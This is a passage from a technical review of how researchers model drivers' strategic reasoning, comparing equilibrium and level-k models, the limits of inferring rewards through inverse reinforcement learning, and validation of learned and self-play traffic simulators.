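| Preparing to turn left | 12.5 | 27.7 | Nash with errors |
| Turning left | 47.3 | 79.3 | Level-0, maxmin |
| Preparing to turn right | 29.7 | 101.1 | Mixed population |
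| Turning right | 174.1 | 860.5 | Level-0, maxmax |
| Driving aggressively | 55.4 | 117.6 | Level-0, maxmax |
| Pedestrian present | 37.1 | 57.1 | Nash with errors |

Even the worst-fitting model matched drivers in the middle of a right turn more closely than the best-fitting model matched drivers preparing to turn left. A precision of 190.8 corresponds to an average loss of about 0.005, on a scale where total reward can range from −0.75 to 1. Some of the difference may have little to do with how well people reason, because a driver halfway through a right turn may have few options that differ much in reward. Their losses would then be small under almost any model.

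### Why this does not settle the dispute

Sarkar and Czarnecki set the reward weights by hand, giving 0.5 to pedestrians and 0.25 each to progress and distance from other vehicles. Other weights could change the ranking of the models.

Suppose drivers in the crossing game go 27% of the time. If the analyst has fixed b at 1, a model of level-1 drivers who expect others to go fits this rate perfectly at λ = 1, while Nash equilibrium with errors predicts 50%. But if drivers would rather not go first, so that b is −1, stopping is always better. The only equilibrium is then for both drivers to stop, and a driver who goes by mistake loses one point. Nash equilibrium with errors then also predicts 27% at λ = 1. Sarkar and Czarnecki suggest learning the weights from the recordings as a next step.

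The hierarchy also stopped at level 1, so the study didn't test drivers who expect others to reason about them. This omission may be serious, because when Wright and Leyton-Brown removed level 2 from quantal level-k, the likelihood of the held-out laboratory choices fell by a factor of about 10²¹. The drop might be smaller for drivers, because level-0 players there chose at random, and maxmax or maxmin is a more sensible starting point. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) makes the related point that behaviour can be fairly sophisticated without being strategic.

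The winning models also allow errors, and their measure of error is lenient. In the crossing game with b = 1, going and stopping each belong to an equilibrium, so neither counts as a mistake, and two drivers who both go and crash would each have a loss of zero. This can make Nash models look precise whenever a game has several equilibria. It helps them less in predicting held-out choices, because a model that assigns zero loss to both actions must split its probability between them. The predictions are therefore better evidence for equilibrium than the precision figures.

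The setting may also have helped, because traffic lights and priority rules determine who should go first at a signalised intersection, which removes much of the uncertainty that makes equilibrium implausible. Drivers had less guidance at the merges where Tian and colleagues found that varying the level of reasoning helped. Those tests didn't include an equilibrium model, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

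### Patterns that could tell the models apart

An overall accuracy score doesn't show which kinds of behaviour a model gets wrong. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) classifies encounters by what each road user does with the right of way and whether they later react to the other.

| Initial choice | Keeps to it | Changes in response to the other |
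|---|---|---|
| Has the right of way and proceeds | Unresponsive adherence | Responsive adherence |
| Has the right of way and waits | Unresponsive relinquishment | Responsive relinquishment |
| Lacks the right of way and proceeds | Unresponsive violation | Responsive violation |

Someone who waits without the right of way is also following the rules. Separate labels apply to people who accelerate unusually hard when setting off, and to those who resolve the conflict by taking another path, such as a pedestrian who walks behind a car. If both parties stop, they are in a deadlock until one moves.

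A computer can assign most of these labels from the sequence of "wait" and "proceed" decisions. For example, a driver with the right of way who proceeds, then waits, then proceeds again shows responsive adherence.

Sarkar and colleagues used the labels to compare two models. In one, all road users are level-1 and expect others to be maxmax. In the other, they play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating at any point in the game. The team simulated 1,250 encounters between a pedestrian with the right of way and a car turning right, and 2,500 between two turning cars, with various speeds and tolerances for risk.

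The models produced some common outcomes at different rates. In encounters with a pedestrian, the car waited while the pedestrian crossed, as the law requires, in about 30% of level-1 cases but fewer than 10% of equilibrium cases. In encounters between two cars, the equilibrium model more often had the driver with the right of way set off and then stop because the other driver cut across.

Researchers could look for these differences by labelling real encounters in the same way. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate their categories with real video clips but did not count how often each occurs in traffic, so their comparison can't show which model is more realistic. The frequencies in their simulations also depend on the speeds and risk tolerances they chose.

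The simulations show why observers should be careful about inferring shallow reasoning from a lack of reaction. In both models, road users with the right of way often kept to their first choice, although nobody was distracted. A pedestrian who walks steadily in front of a turning car may not have seen it, or may have correctly concluded that it will stop.

### Tests from 2026

Khakpour and colleagues' study of Washington intersections, published in October 2026, offers newer evidence for equilibrium. Their Nash game was the most accurate of five models at predicting held-out vehicles from their routes alone. In cross-validation, its error was 3.61 metres lower than that of a calibrated SUMO traffic simulator and 0.93 metres lower than that of a maximum entropy IRL model.

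Neither of those comparisons isolates how drivers reason about each other, since the models also differ in other ways. The better comparison is between the Nash game and the variant where each driver plans against fixed predictions, the closest of the five to a level-1 model. The Nash game outperformed it by about 0.3 metres, a difference that was statistically significant but small. None of the models included drivers at level 2 or above.

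The timing of drivers' reactions also doesn't show whether they are closer to equilibrium or to limited reasoning. Li and colleagues found that when one driver visibly reacts before the other, the order usually stays the same during the encounter, which is a reason to consider leader–follower models. But simultaneous action is equally compatible with Nash equilibrium and level-k reasoning, because both can describe people who choose without seeing each other's move.

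Equilibrium models have also had some success with pedestrians. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) put people in front of a physical automated vehicle in a controlled experiment and found that a model called Sequential Chicken could explain their behaviour. In this model, two road users heading for the same spot repeatedly choose whether to slow down, and their choices form an equilibrium at each step. This is weaker evidence for equilibrium than if the model had predicted behaviour better than a rival, and people may treat a machine differently from a human driver.

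Some recent criticism of equilibrium challenges only the assumption that drivers are perfectly rational. *EvoQRE* (2026) argues that drivers systematically violate this assumption of Nash equilibrium because of perceptual noise, cognitive limits and differing attitudes to risk. It proposes replacing Nash with quantal response equilibrium, which still requires drivers to have correct expectations about one another.

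### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of equilibrium can argue that it predicts real driving better than the laboratory results would suggest. In both Waterloo and Washington, equilibrium models that allow for error or delayed perception predicted held-out driving better than most or all of the alternatives tested. These results don't show that drivers play exact equilibria, or that they calculate one to make decisions. The results are also weak evidence against deeper level-k models, which neither study included.

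Supporters of limited reasoning have stronger evidence about people's first attempts at unfamiliar games, and a plausible explanation for encounters in which both drivers hesitate or both go. They can also cite Sarkar and colleagues' later work at intersections, where simple automata matched more encounters than an equilibrium with safety thresholds did. But they have no test on real traffic in which a level-k model outperforms a noisy equilibrium model when both use learned rewards.

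Such a test would need to include situations where the theories disagree. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite earlier findings that cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium often make similar predictions. In the crossing game at λ = 1, a level-3 driver goes 47% of the time and a driver in the quantal response equilibrium goes 50% of the time, so distinguishing them reliably would take thousands of crossings.

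At λ = 5, the outcomes for pairs of drivers are more informative. Two level-1 drivers both stop about 98% of the time. If drivers follow a custom about who goes first, as in one of the lopsided quantal response equilibria, they both stop only about 1% of the time. Without a custom, in the symmetric equilibrium, they both stop a quarter of the time. A useful experiment would therefore record how often both drivers stop at an unfamiliar junction, and whether this changes as the same people get used to it.

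## Whether rewards can be separated from reasoning ability

Suppose drivers at the crossing stop 70% of the time, each independently of the other, and an analyst wants to infer b, the benefit of going first compared with both stopping. If a driver expects the other to stop with probability q, going is worth (4 + b)q and stopping is worth 1 + 3q. The advantage of going is therefore

(1 + b)q − 1.

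Each model of reasoning supplies a value of q and a rule for turning the advantage into a choice.

- Nash equilibrium: drivers expect the true rate, so q is 0.7, and they randomise only if the advantage is zero. Solving 0.7(1 + b) = 1 gives b = 0.43.
- Quantal response equilibrium: q is still 0.7, but drivers make errors. The precision formula sets the logarithm of the odds of going equal to λ times the advantage. The odds are 30 to 70 and their logarithm is −0.85. At λ = 1 the advantage must be −0.85, so b = −0.78. At λ = 5 it must be −0.17, so b = 0.19.
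- Level-1 reasoning: drivers expect to meet a level-0 driver who picks at random, so q is 0.5. The advantage must again be −0.85 or −0.17, which gives b = −0.69 at λ = 1 and b = 0.66 at λ = 5.

All five answers fit the data exactly, but they differ on whether going first is worth more than both drivers stopping. This difference affects predictions when the situation changes. If the other driver has clearly stopped, a driver with b = −0.78 and λ = 1 will go 31% of the time, while one with b = 0.66 and λ = 5 will go 96% of the time.

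The assumed depth of reasoning can also change the sign of b. At a precision of λ = 5, assuming level-2 instead of level-1 reasoning makes b negative (−0.12).

### Adding more crossings

Suppose the same drivers also use a crossing where a collision would be worse, so the payoff when both go is −2 instead of 0. The advantage of going is then (3 + b)q − 3. If b keeps the value inferred at the first crossing, each model makes a definite prediction for the second.

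In the Nash equilibrium, drivers stop with probability 3/3.43, or 87.5%. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, they stop 78% of the time. If others stop at that rate, the advantage of going is −1.27, and a driver with that advantage also stops 78% of the time. A level-1 driver with λ = 1 still expects the other driver to stop half the time, so the advantage of going is −1.85 and the level-1 driver stops 86% of the time.

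The second crossing therefore separates some models much better than others. An analyst would need about 70 or 80 independent choices to favour either Nash or quantal response equilibrium over the other by ten to one. Separating Nash from level-1 reasoning would take about 4,000 choices.

These figures assume that the analyst knows λ. At λ = 5, the level-1 model predicts that drivers stop 99.7% of the time, which is easy to tell apart from 87.5%. But an analyst who doesn't know λ can adjust it to fit the data. If drivers stop 70% of the time at the first crossing and 87.5% at the second, Nash equilibrium fits both rates with b = 0.43, and level-1 reasoning fits both with b = −0.54 and λ = 1.1.

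A third crossing, where the payoff when both drivers go is −4, would help. The Nash model predicts that drivers will stop there 92% of the time and the level-1 model predicts 95%, so a couple of hundred choices would separate them. Each new crossing adds one equation, and a model can fail to fit the data only once there are more equations than adjustable quantities. The test requires b and λ to be the same at every crossing, and the analyst to know how much worse the collisions are.

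### Why behaviour alone is not enough

More crossings help because each model has a fixed rule for turning rewards into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without assuming such a rule. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

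"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Take a driver who yields at every merge. The driver may like yielding and always choose the action with the greatest immediate reward. They may want nothing in particular and yield out of habit. Or they may hate yielding and always choose the action they like least. Watching more merges won't rule out any of these explanations, because an observer can make each one fit whatever the driver does.

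The precision formula has a similar problem, because reversing the sign of λ and of every payoff leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers exclude this by requiring λ to be at least zero, which is a reasonable assumption but not one they inferred from the recordings.

Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to separate rewards from reasoning ability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that the three odd descriptions are close to the simplest possible, since a short program can build each of them from the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what people want from its opposite.

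These results depend on choosing a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person would be longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. A system with no other information about the true reward can't guarantee that its loss will stay below half of the worst possible loss.

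They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. The need for them is less of a problem for research on driving than it may seem, because few people would object to assuming that drivers dislike crashes. The 70% example is more troubling in practice, because its models all make fairly ordinary assumptions and still give different signs for b.

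### When the model of reasoning is slightly wrong

Even if researchers choose sensible assumptions, some will be slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses which departures from the assumed model lead to faulty conclusions about a single agent's reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors can be. It compares reward functions by how they rank possible policies. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank every policy the same way and 1 if their rankings are exact opposites.

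A wrong value of λ is harmless by this standard. In the 70% example, the ranking stays the same even though the sign of b changes, because stopping beats going at both precisions as long as others stop 70% of the time. The sign changes because the analyst has fixed the other payoffs at 4, 1 and 0 and can't rescale them. But the two values of b can rank the two actions differently when traffic changes. A driver with b = 0.19 does better by going once others stop more than 84% of the time, while a driver with b = −0.78 never does.

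Mistakes about the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, can be much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake can produce an error of 0.5 on their scale, which they consider very large. This happens because a reward can include an early bonus that is repaid later, the kind of term that multi-agent adversarial IRL tries to filter out. The bonus and repayment cancel exactly under the correct discount factor, however large they are, but a slightly different one leaves a small fraction of the bonus, which can outweigh everything else in the reward if the bonus is enormous.

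The same is true of mistakes about the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. This matters for traffic because an analyst who treats the other drivers as part of the surroundings builds assumptions about how they react into the transition function. A slightly wrong model of the other drivers could therefore, in principle, lead to a badly wrong reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2024, extends these results to a wide class of behavioural models.

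But these are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including ones with bonuses that no driver has. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem. In the crossing game, where only b is unknown, changing q from 0.70 to 0.69 at λ = 1 leaves b at −0.78 to two decimal places. A reward with terms for progress, comfort and safety leaves more room for error than b alone, but far less than an unrestricted reward.

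Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. A driver who goes 51% of the time and one who goes 49% of the time behave almost identically, but they rank the two actions in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1. But a driver this close to indifference loses very little if someone gets the ranking wrong.

### What mistakes reveal

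Errors can also make rewards easier to infer, because how often people choose the worse action shows how much worse they think it is. Suppose others stop 90% of the time and a perfectly rational driver always goes. The analyst learns only that b is above 0.11. If a driver with λ = 1 goes 69% of the time in the same traffic, the analyst can calculate that b is 1.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for a leader who commits to a strategy and watches how a follower responds. If the leader has m actions and can see the exact probabilities of the follower's responses, m suitably different strategies are enough to recover the follower's payoffs, however many actions the follower has. But for each of its own actions, the leader can recover only the differences between the follower's payoffs, because adding the same amount to all of them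 doesn't change the follower's responses.

A leader who sees individual responses instead of probabilities needs a number of observations that grows in proportion to

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of follower actions, ε sets the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest response. Earlier methods that assumed perfect best responses could need exponentially many observations in the worst case. Very precise followers are still hard to learn from, because they rarely make the mistakes that would reveal their payoffs.

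Wu and colleagues take λ as known, citing experimental estimates of 4 to 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. In their games, the leader also chooses which situations the follower faces. Their simulations worked much better when the observations were concentrated on ten leader strategies than when they were spread over 100 to 10,000. Observations in traffic recordings are usually spread even more thinly, because no two merges are quite the same.

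An automated car could choose its own tests of other drivers, which isn't possible with traffic that has already been recorded. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader picks the action that should reveal most about the follower's costs, or balances learning against its own costs. In simulations, this kind of exploration brought the leader to its best strategy sooner. On a real road, the car would be experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it, and the most informative manoeuvre may be unsafe.

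Another approach compares people of different ability. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that an analyst watches one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and knows an upper limit on how much each weaker one loses. For example, others at the crossing might stop 70% of the time. If an optimal driver goes, b must be at least 0.43. If a weaker driver stops and loses at most 0.2 points by doing so, b must also be at most 0.71.

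Weaker demonstrators help only if they behave differently from the optimal one. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers, which fits well because teams have professionals, test drivers and beginners, and lap times measure their skill. Ordinary traffic has no lap times, so an analyst would already need to know what a commuter wants to work out how much the commuter loses by hesitating.

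*Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Wang and Klabjan, 2018) presents a way to infer rewards without knowing each player's ability. It studies zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The method computes a Nash equilibrium for the current estimate of the reward, measures how far the demonstrators fall short of it, and adjusts the reward to shrink the gap. In simulations, it recovered rewards well from demonstrations of varying quality.

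The method allows for suboptimal play, but looking for the smallest gap still favours rewards that make people appear competent. The same principle would give b = 0.43 for the drivers who stop 70% of the time, because the gap is then zero. It would give that answer even if the drivers had a quite different b and often made mistakes.

### Estimating rewards and precision together

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be inferred about rewards from a quantal response equilibrium when λ is known and the game is zero-sum. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities turns the equilibrium conditions into m + n − 2 linear equations for the reward weights, where m and n are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The weights have a unique solution only if there are as many independent equations as weights. Otherwise, the method estimates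 the whole set of weights that fit.

The same count explains the 70% example. Two drivers with two actions each give two equations, but the drivers are interchangeable, so the equations are identical. That leaves one equation for two unknowns, b and λ.

If the size of the payoffs is also unknown, more equations of this kind won't help, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with this by fixing the overall size of the reward weights. Their method, published in November 2025, estimates the weights and the temperature, which is 1/λ, from the same data. It identifies both in a zero-sum game under four conditions:

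- The reward is a weighted sum of features that the analyst knows.
- The analyst knows the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).
- There are as many independent equations as weights.
- The players don't all choose completely at random, since random choices would contain no trace of the rewards.

The method first uses least squares to estimate the weights divided by the temperature. Suppose this gives 1.5 and 2, a vector of length 2.5. If the true weight vector has length 1, the temperature must be 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8.

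Virk and colleagues tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2. They compared it with a standard method that has to assume a temperature. The table gives the average error in the weights after 10,000 observations, over 50 trials.

| Temperature used | Error |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the data | 0.124 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.503 |
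| 4 | 1.045 |

The last two errors are large almost entirely because the weights have the wrong scale. The relative weights are still about right. Assuming half the true temperature halves every weight, which alone produces an error of 0.5 when the true weight vector has length 1. Assuming double the temperature doubles every weight, which produces an error of 1. The new method did slightly better than the one with the correct temperature, probably because only the new method was given the true length of the weight vector.

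Virk and colleagues also tested their own method with weights of lengths from a tenth to ten times the true length. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights remained accurate. Analysts can therefore use the method to learn how a driver trades safety against progress without knowing λ, but not how strongly the driver cares about both. If an analyst sets every driver's weights to length 1, a driver who cares twice as much about everything will appear to be twice as precise.

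The test also involved only simulated players in zero-sum games. Driving isn't zero-sum, because both drivers lose in a collision. The players also had correct expectations about each other, as quantal response equilibrium requires, so the method can't be used to distinguish a driver with unusual preferences from one with mistaken expectations about other drivers.

Even a good estimate of λ may not measure reasoning ability. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a family of economic models that give the same formula for choice probabilities. In the economic models, people always choose the best action, but they respond to things the observer can't see. A low λ could therefore reflect gaps in the recording, like the missing pedestrians in the earlier example, rather than careless choices.

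Recording errors could also be mistaken for the driver's errors. Bergerson describes a simulated two-person balancing task in which methods based on Nash equilibrium performed worse once measurement noise passed a certain level.

### Which restrictions traffic data can supply

Recordings make it easy to calculate features such as speed, acceleration and distance, but the analyst still has to decide which ones drivers care about. The features must also vary separately. If drivers at a site gain time only by accepting smaller gaps, the analyst can't tell from the data how much time and gap size each matter to them. For a similar reason, Khakpour and colleagues' weight on avoiding conflicts was hard to estimate precisely.

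The data don't determine the normalisation. Fixing the length of the weight vector is harmless if only relative weights matter. Without further restrictions, a single agent's reward can also include bonuses that later penalties cancel out, with no effect on behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies such a reward only up to a term that depends on the state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how a normalisation can select one reward from those that fit equally well, but the selected reward needn't be the true one.

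Economists who study competing firms often assume they know the payoff for one action, usually staying out of the market. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes this as a strong restriction. It would be even stronger for drivers, because a driver who waits loses time and may annoy the driver behind. The paper also considers treating rivals as interchangeable. That might be reasonable for two similar cars in the through lane, but not for a car and a lorry.

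A drone usually records each driver only once, for a few seconds, so the analyst has to pool different drivers to compare behaviour across several situations. This makes it convenient to assume that drivers share the same rewards. But if half the drivers always stop and the other half stop 40% of the time, the average is again 70%, and no single value of b describes both groups. Pooling also assumes that drivers have the same precision and depth of reasoning, which is part of what the analyst wants to find out.

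Roads supply many different situations. The most useful ones change what a driver expects the other driver to do without changing the first driver's own payoffs. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) uses this kind of variation to identify payoffs in games with two actions. A survey, *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), describes a stronger result, in which an analyst who also knows players' beliefs in two situations can recover both their beliefs and their payoffs without assuming equilibrium.

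Suppose drivers at the crossing go 73% of the time when the other car plainly can't move, and 27% of the time when it plainly won't stop. The log odds of going are then 1 and −1. At an ambiguous crossing with the same payoffs, drivers go 38% of the time, so the log odds are −0.49. Because the log odds rise linearly with q, drivers there must think the other car is about 26% likely to stop. In fact, the other cars stop 62% of the time. The drivers are too pessimistic, so they are not in equilibrium, and the analyst can tell this without knowing b or λ.

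The survey describes a study of fast-food chains that found biased beliefs at Burger King. When the researchers assumed correct beliefs, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition. Mistaken beliefs can therefore distort payoff estimates in real data, although opening a restaurant is a much slower decision than joining a motorway.

Suitable variation is harder to find on the road. A faster oncoming car is less likely to stop, but it also makes a collision worse, so it changes both the driver's beliefs and the payoffs. A stop sign facing only the other driver is better, as long as drivers don't care who would be blamed for a crash. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) shows that characteristics specific to one player, if they vary widely enough, can identify payoffs and help distinguish between solution concepts. A sign that is either present or absent doesn't vary widely,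 but it can provide the two situations in which beliefs are nearly certain.

In a driving simulator, the same people can meet cars that always stop, cars that never stop and cars driven by other participants, while the speeds and distances stay the same. Siebinga and colleagues' merging experiment shows that researchers can collect many repeated choices from each person. Researchers could also ask participants before each choice how likely they think the other driver is to stop, and compare the answers with the beliefs inferred from their driving.

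## Whether learned rewards predict driving in new situations

Researchers who report that a learned reward predicts driving may have run any of four tests, which differ a lot in difficulty:

- Training fit: the model gives a high probability to the recordings that supplied the reward.
- Held-out encounters: it reproduces other encounters from the same place.
- New site: it predicts driving on a road that contributed nothing to the training data.
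- Unfamiliar behaviour: it predicts how drivers respond when another road user does something that the training data rarely or never contained.

For the drivers who stop 70% of the time, a model containing only that number would fit the recordings and predict next month's encounters at the same place as well as any theory of what drivers want. Each of the conflicting rewards inferred under the different solution concepts would do equally well. The analyst can tell these rewards apart only by looking at a different situation, such as encounters where the other car has clearly stopped.

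A learned reward can fit the training data and predict held-out encounters well just by summarising what drivers usually do at one place. Those averages may no longer apply at a new site or with an unfamiliar road user, so predicting well there requires a reward that captures why drivers act as they do. The new situation must also differ in ways that matter to drivers, because a second merge with the same layout, traffic and customs provides little more than extra held-out data.

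Training fit is especially easy to improve without learning anything about rewards. Suppose two drivers with b = 1 and λ = 1 each have a 50% chance of going, as in the quantal response equilibrium, and by chance one goes in seven of ten encounters and the other in three. The equilibrium model gives these 20 choices a log-likelihood of −13.9. A level-k model can treat the first driver as level-0, who goes 73% of the time, and the second as level-1, who goes 39% of the time. This raises the log-likelihood to −12.4, although the reward is the same and the levels fit only chance variation. Over the drivers' next 20 choices, the level-k model's expected log-likelihood would be −15.3, compared with −13.9 for the equilibrium model.

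Testing on held-out encounters exposes this kind of overfitting, but not a wrong reward that offsets a wrong model of how drivers reason, because the two errors will usually cancel again at the same site. Tian and colleagues' 15 test merges have this limitation, as does what Huang and colleagues call a robustness test, which used new scenes from the same highway data.

### The Delft validation study

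A learned reward can fail even in the encounters it was learned from. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, examined a driver model from an interaction-aware controller, software that plans an automated car's moves by predicting how people will respond to them. The model, by Sadigh and colleagues (2016), came with enough mathematical detail and code for them to replicate it. As far as they knew, nobody had checked such models against natural driving before putting them in a controller.

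The human driving data came from highD, a set of 60 drone recordings from six places on German highways. The researchers left out three recordings with a merging lane and extracted all 5,581 cases in which a driver moved one lane to the left. They excluded moves to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the model's reward has no term for that rule.

The reward has four features: driving near a desired speed, keeping to the middle of a lane, staying on the road, and keeping away from other cars. Siebinga and colleagues learned separate weights for each lane change. The fitting failed for 2,302 lane changes (41%), apparently because the algorithm kept moving toward weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed. This left 3,279 simulated drivers.

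They put each simulated driver back into the scene from which its reward weights had been learned and gave it exact knowledge of where the other cars would go. This is probably close to the easiest test possible. In the tactical stage, they checked which manoeuvre each simulated driver made, given that the real drivers had all changed lanes.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
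| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another car | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If we also count the failed fits, the method reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes. An average position error could have hidden much of this failure, since a simulated car that sideswipes its neighbour may be only a metre or two from the real car's position.

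In the operational stage, Siebinga and colleagues looked at how the remaining simulated drivers carried out their manoeuvres. The simulated lane changes had roughly the right shape but came too late. At the moment of changing lanes, the average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second for the simulated drivers and 0.19 for the real ones. These values are equivalent to about two and five seconds before the car would hit the one ahead if both kept their speed. The average time needed to cover the gap to the car ahead was 0.85 seconds for the simulated drivers and 1.05 for the real ones.

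The simulated drivers who stayed in lane did worse. Real drivers drift back and forth around a preferred gap to the car ahead, but most of the simulated ones closed in and tailgated.

### Rewards, interaction or features

Siebinga and colleagues mainly blame the features. The collision feature depends only on distance, so it penalises driving alongside another car even when both are moving at the same speed. A driver who pulls into a busy left lane gets close to other cars, and the fitted reward can match this behaviour only if collision avoidance has a low weight. With that weight, the simulated driver gains nothing by changing lanes, so it stays in its lane and hits the slower car ahead. With hand-picked weights, the same features would probably have led to a mistimed lane change instead of a crash.

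The planning horizon was also very short. Siebinga and colleagues kept the original model's five steps but took the length of each step from the video's frame rate, so the simulated drivers looked only a fifth of a second ahead, or about six metres at the average speed in the data. Squeezing into a slow left lane to pass a truck further on will hardly ever increase a driver's reward within six metres, whatever the weights. A longer horizon might have prevented some of the failures, but they left testing one for future work.

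The interaction model is a less likely cause of the crashes into the car ahead. The simulated drivers knew that car's path exactly, and a driver in front seldom responds to the one behind, so Nash equilibrium or level-k reasoning would have predicted nearly the same motion. The interaction model could matter more for the decision to pull into the left lane, which depends on whether a driver there will make room. The recording shows how much room the driver got, but the driver may have expected more or less.

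This is strong evidence against one reward function with one short horizon, but weak evidence about IRL or solution concepts in general. Siebinga and colleagues similarly argue that an IRL model with different features is a different model and needs its own validation. They suggest replacing distance with time to collision.

### Predicting traffic without inferring rewards

Many researchers now simulate traffic without inferring anyone's reward. One of the best-known imitation models is SMART, a neural network that divides motion into short standard pieces and predicts each road user's next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word.

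Other simulators use self-play, in which a program learns by driving among copies of itself. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their program one point for reaching its destination and subtracted one for colliding or leaving the road. They also penalised it for straying too far from a policy that imitates 30 minutes of human driving. They tested it on 10,000 held-out scenes from Waymo's recordings, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The program caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for a version of SMART that had learned from 52 days of driving.

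SMART still looked more human, scoring 0.755 for realism, while the self-play program scored 0.725 with the human data and 0.680 without. The score comes from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) and measures roughly how probable the simulator makes the recorded behaviour. Besides *Human-like autonomy*, two other papers suggest that self-play can compete here. The method in *SPACeR* (2025), which keeps self-play close to an imitation model, beat SMART on overall realism and had fewer collisions. The policy in *TerraZero* (2026) learns without any recorded human driving.

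These scores mostly concern held-out encounters. Montali and colleagues wanted simulated road users to respond to anything an automated car might do, but the recordings show only how people responded to one course of events. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) therefore made one car repeat its recorded path while the simulator controlled everyone else. In one scene, that car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. The simulator GUMP had a higher realism score than another simulator, TrafficBots, but also a higher rate of confusion, at 36% of scenes compared with 17%. The rate for SMART was under 1%.

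Reward-free imitation has more trouble at new sites. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation policy in Boston and moved it to Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in only 42% of scenes. They then trained it by self-play on a map of Singapore, with a simple reward for arriving and penalties for colliding or leaving the road, while keeping it close to the Boston policy. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when they stopped training, and its realism score rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. A policy that imitated 3,200 scenes from Singapore had a success rate of only 55% and a realism score of 0.70.

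This result is evidence against the view that driving in a new city requires inferred rewards. It also supports the idea that rewards transfer better than habits, because the policy adapted by pursuing a reward on the new map. Wang and colleagues wrote that reward by hand and took the human style of driving from Boston. Much of the gain came from staying on the road, and they accept that a map can't supply local driving customs. It is still unknown whether inferred rewards would help with those customs.

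In *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) transferred a model between two intersections in the INTERACTION dataset. After one pass through recordings from the new site, it did nearly as well as a model fully trained there. This is an easier test than predicting driving at a site without any data from it. They also trained the model with rewards for matching the same five interaction features they used to score it.

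Policies trained by self-play clearly do worse among unfamiliar road users. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested a self-play policy in 1,000 highly interactive scenes with different kinds of traffic. The policy scored 59 out of 100 among policies of its own kind, 40 among cautious drivers and 37 among cars repeating recorded human paths. SMART's score fell from 37 among copies of itself to 10 among the cautious drivers. The scores measure safe and comfortable driving, so a low score doesn't prove that a policy would predict people badly. But they do show that how well a policy drives among familiar partners is a poor guide to how well it drives among others.

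### What inferred rewards might add

The main reason to infer rewards is to predict what drivers will do after conditions change. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, explains that an analyst can use a learned preference, such as one for safer roads, to work out the best route to a new destination. This works only if the preference is stable. If the inferred reward also reflects local congestion or sensor errors, their effects will carry over to predictions for the new place.

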